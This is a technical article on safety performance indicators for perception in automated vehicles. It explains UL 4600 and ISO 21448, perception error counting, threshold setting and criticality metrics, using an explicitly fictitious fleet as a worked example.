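# Safety performance indicators for perception in deployed automated vehicles

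## What perception does and why its quality must be measured on the road

An automated vehicle depends on its perception, the sensors and software that turn raw measurements into a list of surrounding objects with positions, speeds and classes. Before release, developers estimate how often this list is wrong by running the software on recorded and labelled data. After release, the vehicle encounters streets, weather and people that are not in that data. UL 4600, the American safety standard for autonomous products, therefore requires developers to keep checking their estimates in service with safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a statement in the developer's safety argument. Perception errors are hard to measure in service because a vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian has no record of the failure.

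### From raw measurements to an object list

Automated vehicles typically carry at least cameras, radar and lidar (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*). A camera records colour and texture, which helps to tell a pedestrian from a post, but it gives distance only indirectly. Radar measures range and relative speed from the echoes of radio waves it sends out. Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points that outlines shapes in three dimensions.

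Detection software, today mostly neural networks, marks the objects it finds in each frame (such as one camera image or one lidar sweep) with a box, a class and a confidence score. A tracker then links these detections across frames. It predicts where each known object should be by now, matches the new detections to those predictions, and updates each object's position and speed. The resulting record of one object over time is called a track. Trackers usually wait for several consistent detections before opening a track, to avoid mistaking noise for objects, and they keep the track for a short while after detections stop, for instance when a pedestrian passes behind a parked van. Fusion combines data from different sensors. Some designs pool the raw data before detection, while others produce a separate object list for each sensor and then merge the lists.

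The planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed, works from the fused list and does not account for road users missing from it. Good detection alone does not prevent such omissions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. Its sensors detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software kept only the front half, and the robotaxi drove into the rear.

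### What counts as an error

An object list can be wrong about whether an object exists, about its state (position, speed, size) or about its class. A false negative is a real object that perception misses. A false positive is a reported object that does not exist. A misclassification is a real object with the wrong label, such as a pedestrian labeled as a cyclist.

A false negative can lead to a collision with the missed object. A false positive can make the vehicle brake hard for no reason, which is dangerous when another vehicle is close behind. The effect of a misclassification depends on the planner. For example, a pedestrian labeled as a cyclist is at greater risk if the planner drives less cautiously around cyclists than around pedestrians. Developers can trade false negatives against false positives by changing the minimum confidence score for detections. Raising the minimum removes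 phantom objects but also some real ones.

Applying these definitions requires choices that affect the error count. A tester must match each reported object to a true one within some tolerance. Hoss and colleagues give the example of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, where a report more than 2 metres from the true position does not count as a match. If the software places a pedestrian 2.5 metres from where she stands, the tester records a false negative and a false positive, even though the software detected her. With a tolerance of 3 metres, the same output is a correct detection with a position error. The tolerance is one of many such choices. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) also lists the labelling policy, the treatment of partly hidden objects, the area around the vehicle that the tester regards as relevant to safety, and timing.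 An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without its counting rules, and two developers who quote the same figure may have measured different things.

### The safety case and a fictitious fleet

Perception error rates serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument consists of claims, each a single statement that must be true for it to hold, and broad claims depend on narrower ones. UL 4600 gives developers considerable freedom in how they support these claims. But in the voting version of the standard that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, one claim is that perception performs acceptably, and the evidence for it must include at least the false negative and false positive rates.

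The "stated environment" is the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer designed the system to drive. Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, prefer the UL 4600 definition for its precision. That definition also includes the objects and events that will occur in the environment, so an ODD for a city centre in daylight has to cover wheelchair users and delivery robots as well as speed limits. Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless vehicle has to recognise for itself when it is leaving its ODD, whereas in older systems a human operator kept the machine within its limits, as when a pilot declines to fly into a storm. The vehicle often has to do this with the same sensors that the new conditions have weakened.

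The worked example from here on is a fictitious fleet, whose size and failure rates are all invented. The fleet has 1,000 vehicles, and each meets 200 pedestrians a day. An encounter is one passage of a vehicle near one relevant road user, so the fleet has 200,000 encounters a day. The safety case includes the claim that perception fails to establish a track in time in at most 1 encounter in 100,000. "In time" means early enough for the vehicle to brake or steer clear. At that maximum rate, the fleet would have about 2 failures a day, or about 730 a year.

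A failure in this sense rarely leads to a collision. Most pedestrians stay on the pavement, so the vehicle usually passes someone it never detected without any visible consequence, which leaves the developer with very few events to count.

### What a labelled dataset can support

Before launch, the developer of this fleet would test the claim on a dataset. Vehicles record sensor data, people using software label the true objects in the recordings, and the developer compares the perception output with the labels. Engineers keep the test recordings separate from the training recordings, because a network can do well on examples it was trained on and badly on new ones.

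A failure rate measured on a dataset is an average over the conditions in that dataset. If p(c) is the share of encounters under condition c, and e(c) is the failure rate under that condition, the overall rate is the sum of p(c) × e(c) over all conditions. The shares p(c) differ between the dataset and the road.

Suppose that perception in the fictitious fleet fails in 1 encounter in 200,000 in clear air and in 1 in 1,000 in fog, and that fog makes up 0.1 per cent of the dataset. The measured rate is then about 0.6 failures per 100,000 encounters, well within the claim. If the fleet starts operating in a coastal city where 2 per cent of encounters take place in fog, the rate rises to about 2.5 per 100,000, which is 5 failures a day instead of the permitted 2, even though the software has not changed. The dataset would have given little warning of this, because a million labelled encounters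 would contain about six failures, only one of them in fog.

A developer who knows the local weather can reweight the results and collect more data in fog. The harder problem is conditions that are absent from the dataset, for which there is no estimate of e(c), and conditions that nobody thought to distinguish. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) similarly traces one of the basic errors of machine learning to the fact that the training data are only a sample of the inputs the system can meet. In driving, the sample is usually poor. Hoss and colleagues collect concerns from the literature, including that development data tend not to approximate the ODD well in the open world, and that this world changes, so a dataset that once fitted it goes out of date.

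Their review gives two more reasons to trust the estimate less, even where the conditions match. Neural networks can react very strongly to slight changes in input, for example in the weather, so good results at two neighbouring test points do not guarantee a good result between them. A developer who evaluates successive versions on the same test set will also tend to keep the changes that happen to suit it, so part of the measured improvement exists only on that test set.

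### Why the road supplies no ground truth

Measuring e(c) and p(c) on the road would require the developer to score encounters against the ground truth, the true state of the scene, which no instrument provides. According to a note in the standard ISO 21448, a complete and objective scene can only be modelled in simulation, and what a vehicle or a human driver perceives is "an incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth".

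In a test campaign, engineers can build a substitute, which Hoss and colleagues call a reference. Its data come from a source that is better than the perception under test, though still fallible. People can label recordings frame by frame, satellite receivers with correction signals can measure a position to within a few centimetres, and drones can film a junction from above. But labellers who work from the vehicle's own recordings can hardly mark a pedestrian whom a van hid from all its sensors. A pedestrian can carry a satellite receiver in a backpack, but the backpack changes how the pedestrian appears to the sensors, and members of the public do not carry such receivers. Drones lose sight of people under trees and bridges.

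A fleet has too many encounters for people to check them all. If a labeller needed only one minute per encounter, checking a single day of the fictitious fleet's driving would take more than 400 eight-hour shifts. A developer can review samples, but at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of ordinary size will usually contain no failures. Continuous monitoring therefore has to rely on proxies, which are signals that the vehicle can record without ground truth and that the developer treats as signs of perception error. Examples include a person taking over the controls, a track breaking off, and a radar echo where the camera detects nothing.

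### Insufficiencies, triggers and the four areas of ISO 21448

The failures described so far occur without a broken part. The camera works and the software runs as written, but the vehicle still does not register the pedestrian. Traditional automotive safety engineering, set out in the ISO 26262 series, deals with malfunctions. ISO (2022) published ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, often called SOTIF, to address hazards that arise without a malfunction.

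Its central term is functional insufficiency, which has two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Either can have no effect for years, until a circumstance in the scene, called a triggering condition, turns it into hazardous behaviour. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the poor accuracy of perception, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake. Harm follows only if braking in that situation can hurt someone and nobody regains control in time.

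*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works through this chain for a test robot that drives towards a fixed obstacle and uses four lidars to detect it. Assuming a speed of 50 km/h, a response time of one second and moderate braking, the paper's formula gives a safe distance of about 40 metres, which is normally within lidar range. Heavy snow may shorten that range so much that the robot detects the obstacle too late to stop, which is a false negative during the period when it could still have stopped. In heavy fog, the lidar may report droplets as objects and cause the robot to brake unnecessarily. These examples are expert judgements from an analysis sheet and include no measured rates, but they do show that whether something is a triggering condition depends on the system. The paper suggests adding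 radar to deal with snow, and a robot with radar might pass safely through the same snowfall.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developer knows about them. This gives four areas, illustrated here with examples from the fictitious fleet.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses a dry street by day, and tests show timely tracks | Area 2: fog, which the developer has tested and found to raise the failure rate |
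| **Unknown** | Area 4: an unusual costume that nobody tested and that perception handles well | Area 3: a condition that nobody has tested and under which perception fails |

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the developer treats the two hazardous areas differently. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer assesses the risk and changes the function until the risk is acceptable. For unknown ones, there is nothing specific to change, so the developer has to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Risk also depends on how often the scenarios occur and how severe the harm would be, so one rare fatal scenario can pose more risk than a hundred that cause only a jolt.

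Developers can easily misjudge how often a scenario occurs. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the standard requires developers to consider the dependence between a scenario and its triggering condition. For example, low winter sun and children walking to school occur at the same time of day. A developer who multiplied the two frequencies as if they were independent would underestimate how often perception must detect a child against the glare.

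Koopman and Widen object that the standard presumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. The 2022 edition makes some provision for incomplete specifications. Its new clause on the operation phase requires the developer to define a process for field monitoring before release, since new triggering conditions may emerge and assumptions about the environment may stop being true. As examples of what a vehicle could record, Reichenbächer and colleagues list scenarios that set off an emergency reaction of the system, made the driver take over unexpectedly, or ended with the vehicle in a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. All of these involve a reaction by the system or the driver, so a pedestrian whom perception misses and who stays on the kerb would not trigger a recording.

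## What UL 4600 requires of a safety performance indicator

UL 4600 is a voluntary industry standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Like ISO 21448, it requires a field monitoring process, but it also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) to connect the measurements to individual claims in the safety case.

### The definition

The first edition of UL 4600, from 2020, described SPIs only as performance metrics that relate specifically to safety. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a principal contributor to the standard, found this too general because people tended to use the term for metrics that had little to do with safety. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators*, Koopman and Kane (2021) proposed limiting the term to a "metric supported by evidence that uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim"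 within the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, attribute this wording to the standard itself, citing the 2023 edition.

The metric is a value such as incidents per million kilometres, or the share of pedestrians that one camera misses. "Supported by evidence" means that the value is measured, not calculated from theory. Comparing the value with a threshold gives a result of true or false, and false is an SPI violation. To "condition" a claim is to make it depend on that result. In Koopman and Kane's example, a camera has 1 per cent false negatives. Whether that is good enough depends on what the other sensors contribute and where the vehicle drives, so the percentage alone is not an SPI.

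An SPI for the fictitious fleet's claim about timely tracks would compare the measured share of failures with the limit of 1 in 100,000. The vehicles cannot measure that share without ground truth, so the developer also needs narrower claims about things that vehicles can record. One such claim could be that pedestrian tracks break off unexpectedly in at most 1 encounter in 5,000, which is 40 of the fleet's 200,000 daily encounters.

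A measurement that lacks a threshold or a claim is an ordinary key performance indicator (KPI), a project management term for measures of quality and progress. Koopman and Kane give the example of smooth cornering, which passengers like. Sloppy steering might correlate with crashes, but smooth cornering remains a KPI unless a claim in the safety case depends on it. The same applies to many figures that perception engineers quote, such as average detection accuracy over all object classes.

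An SPI also differs from a safety monitor, which checks one vehicle and may stop it. One broken track on one vehicle does not violate the limit of 40 a day, and only the count for the whole fleet shows whether it is one of the 40 or part of an excess. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. When an incident happens, the developer has to check the fleet's history to find out whether it was the one in the budget.

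### What a violation proves

If an SPI is false, its claim is false. Ratiu and colleagues note that a claim can also fail while its SPI remains true, because the metric detects only some of the ways the claim can fail. Suppose the developer attached the count of broken tracks directly to the claim about timely tracks. A pedestrian whom perception never detects has no track to break, so the count could stay below 40 a day while the vehicles missed far more people than the claim allows.

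Koopman and Kane take a violation to mean that the developer overlooked something or made an assumption that does not hold on the road, and that the safety argument needs repair. The vehicle may still be safe. Ratiu and colleagues expect narrow claims to fail more often than broad ones, and with milder consequences, because safety mechanisms and margins stop many component faults from causing harm.

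How much a long period without violations should count in favour of a claim is less clear. In a safety case without numbers, an SPI can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach numbers to claims so that good performance can raise confidence gradually. Their example is software that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites. In tests before deployment it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. From r successes and s failures they calculate

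- belief in the claim: r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief: s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty: 2 / (r + s + 2)

which gives about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.001. They then add some uncertainty because nobody knows exactly how good the test data are.

In simulated driving, a monitor calculates for each frame the share of cones within a set distance that the software missed. A share above the threshold is a violation. Simply adding these frames to the earlier counts could raise confidence despite violations, because 2 violations in 100 frames is a lower rate than 106 missed cones in 2,440. Herd and Heinemann therefore let frames without violations raise belief step by step, while violations immediately move part of the belief to disbelief. They accept that the result is no longer a standard Bayesian probability, because they consider a quick reaction to violations more important.

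The method shows how the one-way logic can work numerically, but it would be hard to use on public roads. The monitor needs the true positions of the cones, which only the simulator provides. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, but frames recorded close together usually show the same cones in the same light. A vehicle that drove past one easy construction site could therefore accumulate a lot of apparent evidence.

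### The clauses and their editions

A clause number in UL 4600 means little without its edition, because the free downloadable text is a draft. UL (2019) approved the release of this draft, the voting version of 13 December 2019, for personal use. The download page describes the differences from the first edition as minor. The first edition followed on 1 April 2020 and the second on 15 March 2022. The second edition revised the requirements for safety cases, risk assessment, sensors and object tracking, among others (UL Standards & Engagement, *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*). The third edition, published in March 2023, added self-driving trucks, mainly through trucking examples (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

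In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute's catalogue still listed that edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) had predicted an update every year or two.

Chapter 16 is entirely about metrics and SPIs. The table follows Ratiu and colleagues' account of the 2023 edition, except for clause 8.4.1, which follows Hoss and colleagues' description of the 2019 draft. The examples are invented for the fictitious fleet.

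| Clause | Edition | What the developer has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.1.1 | 2023 | Include SPIs in the safety case | Attach an indicator to the claim about broken tracks |
| 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 | 2023 | Define the SPIs | Specify what counts as a broken track and set the limit at 1 in 5,000 encounters |
| 16.3.1 | 2023 | Collect violations and metric data | Have vehicles upload each broken track with the sensor recording |
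| 16.3.2 | 2023 | Improve the product with the SPI data | Retrain the detector on the scenes in which tracks broke |
| 16.3.3 | 2023 | Use other data to check and improve the SPIs' power to predict | Look for near misses that no broken track preceded |
| 8.4.1 | 2019 draft | Support the claim of acceptable perception with at least the false negative and false positive rates | Report both rates for pedestrians |

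Clause 8.4.1 of the draft lists two metrics but sets no thresholds. A false negative rate becomes an SPI only when the developer chooses a limit and ties it to a claim. The draft also doesn't prescribe how to test perception, so the developer chooses the counting rules too. The clause number is reliable only for the draft, because UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists Section 8's requirements for sensors and object tracking among those that the second edition changed.

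Other chapters of the 2023 edition also mention SPIs. Note 9.1.4.6.3 requires developers to link SPI data to the version of the component that produced them. If half of the fictitious fleet received new tracking software in March, the developer could not simply pool broken tracks from the old and new versions. Prompt 14.6.2.2 requires developers who analyse the safety effects of a software update to consider whether the SPIs also need updating. A tracker that keeps lost objects in memory for longer would produce fewer broken tracks without detecting people any better, so the old limit of 40 a day would become too easy to meet.

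"Prompts", or prompt elements, are numbered entries below the clauses. They spell out what the safety case should address, and each is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or pitfall. The first four grades run from most to least binding, while a pitfall warns against a mistake. Prompt 5.4.3.2 of the 2023 edition requires SPIs where evidence concerns aspects of the vehicle that are difficult to reproduce. Prompt 5.6.1.3 highly recommends metrics for the company's safety culture. A typical mistake, described in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) but not quoted from the standard, is to train a network on the data set aside for safety validation.

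The prompts are mainly a checklist. Koopman explained in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that developers need to address only the items that matter for their product, and that the long lists are meant to prevent omissions.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count past harm or incidents, such as collisions. Leading indicators are meant to warn of harm before it occurs. Note 16.2.2.6.2 of the 2023 edition requires developers to supplement lagging indicators with ones that predict mishaps.

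Koopman and Wagner explain why collision counts are not enough. Before deployment, a developer cannot drive far enough to establish a fatality rate. Even 10 million incident-free test miles would leave the developer uncertain how the vehicle handles events that happen once in 100 million miles. After deployment, people would be hurt before a clear trend in crashes emerged. The developer must also reassess safety after each software update, and repeating the full road testing each time would probably cost too much. If near misses are much more common than crashes, developers can find and correct the causes of near misses and gain confidence faster than losses accumulate.

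Support for using both leading and lagging indicators also comes from people not associated with UL 4600. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a British report on how a future regulator could measure the safety of automated vehicles, finds that a single measure from traffic safety statistics is not enough and recommends combining the two kinds of indicator.

Experts sometimes classify the same indicator differently. Ratiu and colleagues class near misses as lagging SPIs, which should capture every incident at the level of the whole vehicle. Koopman (2020), in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics*, calls them leading, since many near misses suggest that a crash will follow. Both descriptions fit, because a near miss is an incident that has occurred and may also predict a worse one.

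Whether a leading indicator predicts harm is an empirical question. Prompt 6.5.1.3 of the 2023 edition highly recommends comparing the predictions of leading metrics with lagging results and recalibrating them continually. Suppose the developer of the fictitious fleet expects one near miss for every 1,000 broken tracks but finds three. The developer then has to triple its estimate of risk, even if the number of broken tracks stays the same. This comparison may be possible within months for near misses, but it takes much longer for serious injuries because the lagging results arrive slowly. The link between a perception indicator and the most severe harm may therefore remain an assumption for years.

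### Koopman's four kinds of indicator

Koopman divides the SPIs of UL 4600 into four kinds.

System-level indicators measure what the whole vehicle does. They include collisions, injuries, near misses and violations of traffic rules. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) adds the rate at which vehicles enter a buffer zone around pedestrians. Such an intrusion may result from a perception error, for example when the software places a pedestrian a metre too far from the vehicle's path. But a vehicle that measures the buffer with its own perception will calculate the wrong distance in this case, and it will record no intrusion for a pedestrian it never detected. Catching these errors requires an outside observer or a later review of the recordings.

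A second group of indicators checks whether measures against known risks work as well as the safety case assumes. Koopman's example is a vehicle with two computers, one of which crashes every ten minutes instead of once a year. Passengers notice nothing because the other computer takes over, but both will fail together much sooner than the developer calculated. The equivalent in perception is an unexpectedly high rate of false negatives in one sensor. Koopman suggests having three sensors vote on whether an object is present and counting how often one is outvoted.

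Such masking can hide many sensor failures. Suppose the safety case assumes that each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and that the sensors fail independently. The probability that at least two of the three miss the same pedestrian is then about 3p², where p is each sensor's miss rate. That is 3 in a million, or about 0.6 encounters a day in the fictitious fleet. If each sensor actually misses 1 in 100, the figure rises a hundredfold to about 60 a day. The number of encounters in which a single sensor misses the pedestrian and is outvoted rises from about 600 to about 5,900 a day, so the developer has plenty of events from which to notice the change using this indicator. The calculation depends on the sensors failing independently. Koopman's 2021 list of possible SPIs accordingly includes the rate at which several sensors fail together.

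Indicators of surprise measure how often the vehicle meets something that its developers did not anticipate. Koopman's examples from perception are objects that the software classifies with low confidence and objects that flicker between classes. The tracker may smooth over the flicker so that the vehicle drives normally, but frequent flicker suggests that the software has trouble classifying some type of object, perhaps one that was absent from the training data. Koopman borrows the idea from software testing, where engineers use the number of new bugs per week to estimate how many remain. If surprises occur every hour during testing, the developer should expect them about as often after deployment. An ordinary programming error that makes a person take over the controls counts as a defect rather than a surprise, because a surprise reveals a gap in the requirements or in the description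 of the ODD.

The last kind of indicator measures how often the vehicle falls back on a safe mode after a fault and how often the fallback works. Suppose the vehicle should slow down and rely on lidar and radar when low sun blinds its cameras. If the fictitious fleet attempts this 500 times a day, 5 attempts fail at a success rate of 99 per cent and 50 fail at 90 per cent. If glare were more frequent than the developer expected, failures would increase even at a 99 per cent success rate, so the safety case needs indicators for both the frequency of fallbacks and their success rate.

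SPIs can also cover work done before the vehicle drives. Koopman's 2021 list includes defect rates in design and maintenance. For perception, a developer could monitor the share of training labels that are wrong or the number of sensors that leave the workshop misaligned. Either figure could reveal a problem before any vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian.

### Alert levels in aviation

The aviation industry used the term "safety performance indicator" (SPI) before UL 4600. *Indicating Safety Performance* (Beatty, 2018) quotes the definition from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, which is a "data-based parameter used for monitoring and assessing safety performance". ICAO pairs each indicator with a safety performance target, the planned objective for that indicator. Koopman and Wagner cite aviation as a model, with reference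 to ICAO's 2009 safety management manual, because the industry uses SPIs to learn from near misses and procedural failures without waiting for accidents.

Koopman and Kane regard their definition as broader than the one used in aviation, which covers metrics from operations and safety management. UL 4600 also includes technical metrics, such as a single sensor's false negatives, and metrics from the design process. The aviation definition, from ICAO, also doesn't link an indicator to a claim that a bad value would refute.

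An alarm's meaning depends on how its threshold is set. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* sets three alert levels at one, two and three standard deviations above an indicator's average for the preceding period, usually the previous year. (The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their average.) If the fictitious fleet averaged 50 broken tracks a day last year, with a standard deviation of 5, this year's alert levels would be 55, 60 and 65. A value of 52 would cause no alert, although the safety case allows only 40. If last year's average had been 20, with a standard deviation of 3, a rise to 30 would cross all three alert levels while the claim still held.

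A developer can use both methods on the same data. The alert levels detect changes, which may be worth investigating even when performance is still acceptable. Performance worse than the safety case permits violates the SPI threshold, even if it has been equally bad for a year.

### What the standard leaves to the developer

UL's *Intent and key principles* states that UL 4600 does not set performance criteria or acceptable levels of risk. The standard is also neutral about technology, so a developer may build perception with or without lidar. It is meant to apply to many kinds of vehicle, and a single limit for false negatives would hardly suit both a delivery robot at walking pace and a truck on a motorway. Without a set limit, one developer could tolerate 1 late track in 100,000 encounters and another 1 in 1,000, and both could conform if each supported its figure with an acceptable argument.

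UL calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" in the scope statement of the 2023 edition, and expects design teams to add items that matter for their vehicle and its ODD. Ratiu and colleagues question whether any set of SPIs can cover the safety case of a complex vehicle in an open world.

The main external check on these choices is an independent assessor. According to Koopman's answers to common questions, the assessor may work for the same company as the developers. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team assess its technical substance. Developers do not have to publish the safety case, and the assessment report covers how far they meet the standard without revealing its contents. The public can therefore know that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 without knowing which perception errors its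 developer monitors or how many the developer accepts.

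## Calibrating an indirect signal against reviewed samples

UL 4600 sets no limits for perception errors, so the developer has to turn each claim into a count that vehicles can report and set a limit for that count. For the fictitious fleet's claim about timely tracks, the developer has to choose a unit of exposure, an event that counts as an error, a threshold and a time window.

### From a claim to a threshold

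The developer can divide errors by kilometres, frames or encounters with pedestrians. Kilometres are easy to count, but if the fleet moved half its driving to motorways, its failures per kilometre would drop even if it detected pedestrians no better. With frames, one failure can count as many errors. At ten frames a second, missing a pedestrian for three seconds counts as 30. Counting encounters avoids both problems. The vehicles have to use their own perception to count them, so the total leaves out undetected pedestrians, but at a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 this hardly changes the total.

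The error event needs a definition that two reviewers would apply in the same way. "In time" could mean that a track exists while the pedestrian is still 40 metres away, roughly the distance a vehicle at 50 km/h needs to stop with moderate braking. Perception cannot meet this rule for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead. If the developer counts such cases, the indicator partly measures how many vans park along the route. If the developer excludes them, the safety case needs a separate claim about how slowly the vehicle passes parked vans.

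A short time window gives quick results but many spurious violations. The claim allows an average of 2 failures a day, and a fleet that fails at exactly this rate will have 3 or more on about one day in three. A long window can hide a bad period. A fleet that normally has 1.5 failures a day would stay below the annual limit of 730 even if it had 10 a day during two weeks of fog.

The threshold can come from a collision budget:

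threshold = tolerated collision rate / probability that a failure leads to a collision

Suppose the developer tolerates one collision caused by a late track per 100 million encounters. At the fleet's 73 million encounters a year, that is about three collisions in four years. If one late track in 1,000 leads to a collision, the developer can allow one late track per 100,000 encounters, which is the limit in its safety case. This allowance covers only late tracks, and the developer has to reserve other shares of its total collision allowance for planning mistakes, brake faults and other causes.

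The probability of a collision is the weakest part of this calculation. The developer cannot wait for enough collisions to measure it, so they have to estimate it in simulation, for example by replaying recorded failures with a pedestrian who steps into the road. If the true value were 1 in 200, the fleet's 730 permitted failures a year would cause between three and four collisions instead of fewer than one, and the threshold would have to be 1 in 500,000.

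The probability also averages very different failures. Suppose that 95 per cent of late tracks are of people who stay on the pavement, with practically no risk of collision, and 5 per cent are of people who are crossing, with a risk of 1 in 50. The average risk is then 1 in 1,000. If a software update halved the pavement failures and doubled the crossing failures, the total number of failures would fall by more than 40 per cent while the expected number of collisions doubled. A separate limit for crossing failures would prevent anyone from mistaking such an update for an improvement.

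Some developers may prefer to set thresholds by experiment. In the thesis *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, Selva Kumar (2024) derived indicators from safety case arguments and tested them on two sets of driving software in a simulator. The monitor raised false alarms and missed some hazards, and Selva Kumar recommends tuning the thresholds to test results and to the driving software. Tuning can find a threshold that separates good from bad test drives, but it does not show how many collisions that threshold would allow on the road.

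### Which errors matter for safety

Several research groups have tried to score perception errors by their likely consequences. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) estimated how much braking or steering each error would demand. They ran three detection and tracking systems on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and compared the output with the labels for cars and trucks. They grouped errors over time, so a car that the software missed for several seconds counted as one error.

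For a missed object, they calculated the braking needed to avoid hitting it and took the highest value during the miss. If the object moves at a constant speed, the required deceleration is

v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a stationary car 30 metres ahead requires about 1.9 m/s², and one 15 metres ahead requires about 4.2 m/s². The study classes a miss as critical from 4 m/s². For a phantom object, it multiplies the average unnecessary braking by the duration, which gives a loss of speed, and classes a loss of 2.5 m/s or more as critical. One phantom that stayed in front of the vehicle for 19 seconds added up to 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h.

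Kaul and colleagues report that 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below their thresholds. These errors are not necessarily harmless, and the counts depend heavily on a preliminary filter that removes objects the vehicle could not hit within five seconds. The filter includes every position reachable by ordinary acceleration, braking and steering, regardless of lane. It kept 98 per cent of the missed objects, including vehicles on the opposite side of the road. About 90 per cent of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path, typically by more than 20 metres.

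A stricter filter, which projects a single path for each vehicle, reduced critical misses on nuScenes from 2,946 to 47 out of about 12,700, or from 23 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The lower figure is not necessarily more accurate, because the stricter filter can fail to detect collisions that happen when someone turns or brakes unexpectedly.

The study has other limits. It uses the 2-metre matching tolerance of nuScenes, so it may count a slightly misplaced object as a miss and give it a high score, even though a planner might cope with the error. The calculation needs labels, so a vehicle cannot perform it while driving. The results do not cover pedestrians, and the developer of the fictitious fleet could not use them to estimate how many late tracks matter. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding errors that deserve closer inspection, not for certification.

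Even so, such scores can change which system looks better. On nuScenes, the CenterPoint system produced about 40,200 phantom cars and AB3DMOT about 36,200, but AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50 per cent more unnecessary loss of speed in total.

*Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compares two other metrics by adding artificial detection errors to nuScenes scenes. Planning KL divergence measures how far the path planned from the detected objects differs from the path planned from the true ones. An error that does not affect the plan scores zero, which is reassuring only if the planner is sound. The Object Criticality Model scores each object by its distance, whether it is on a collision course and how soon a collision would occur. Rønnestad and colleagues found that both metrics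 indicate safety but emphasise different things, and recommend using them together.

A developer may also want to distinguish minor injuries from deaths. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each missed object's criticality by the severity of the possible collision. For pedestrians, severity depends on the vehicle's speed and the person's age. With speeds in km/h, the formula gives a 40-year-old about a 5 per cent probability of dying at 50 km/h and less than 1 per cent at 30 km/h. If the safety case limits deaths instead of collisions, the developer can multiply the probability of a collision by the probability of death and divide the tolerated death rate by the product.

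### Labels made after the drive

These scores, like error rates in general, require someone to establish afterwards what was on the road. People can review a random sample of encounters, which represents the whole fleet, including conditions nobody thought to look for. But if reviewers checked 1,000 random encounters a day, they would find a late track only about once every 100 days. Their attention may also lapse when almost every recording is faultless, and reviewers who see the software's boxes may accept them without looking for people the software missed. Having independent reviewers work without the boxes reduces these errors but costs more.

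Targeted review focuses on suspicious encounters, such as those in which a track broke off. It finds many more failures per hour of work, but the share of failures in a targeted sample is a poor estimate of the share on the road. To correct for this, the developer has to weight each reviewed encounter by the inverse of its probability of entering the sample. Suppose that reviewers check every suspicious encounter in the fictitious fleet and 1 in 1,000 of the others. Each failure they find among the others then represents 1,000 failures. If the suspicious encounters contain half of all late tracks, reviewers will find a late track among the others only about once in 1,000 days, and the estimate will jump when they do.

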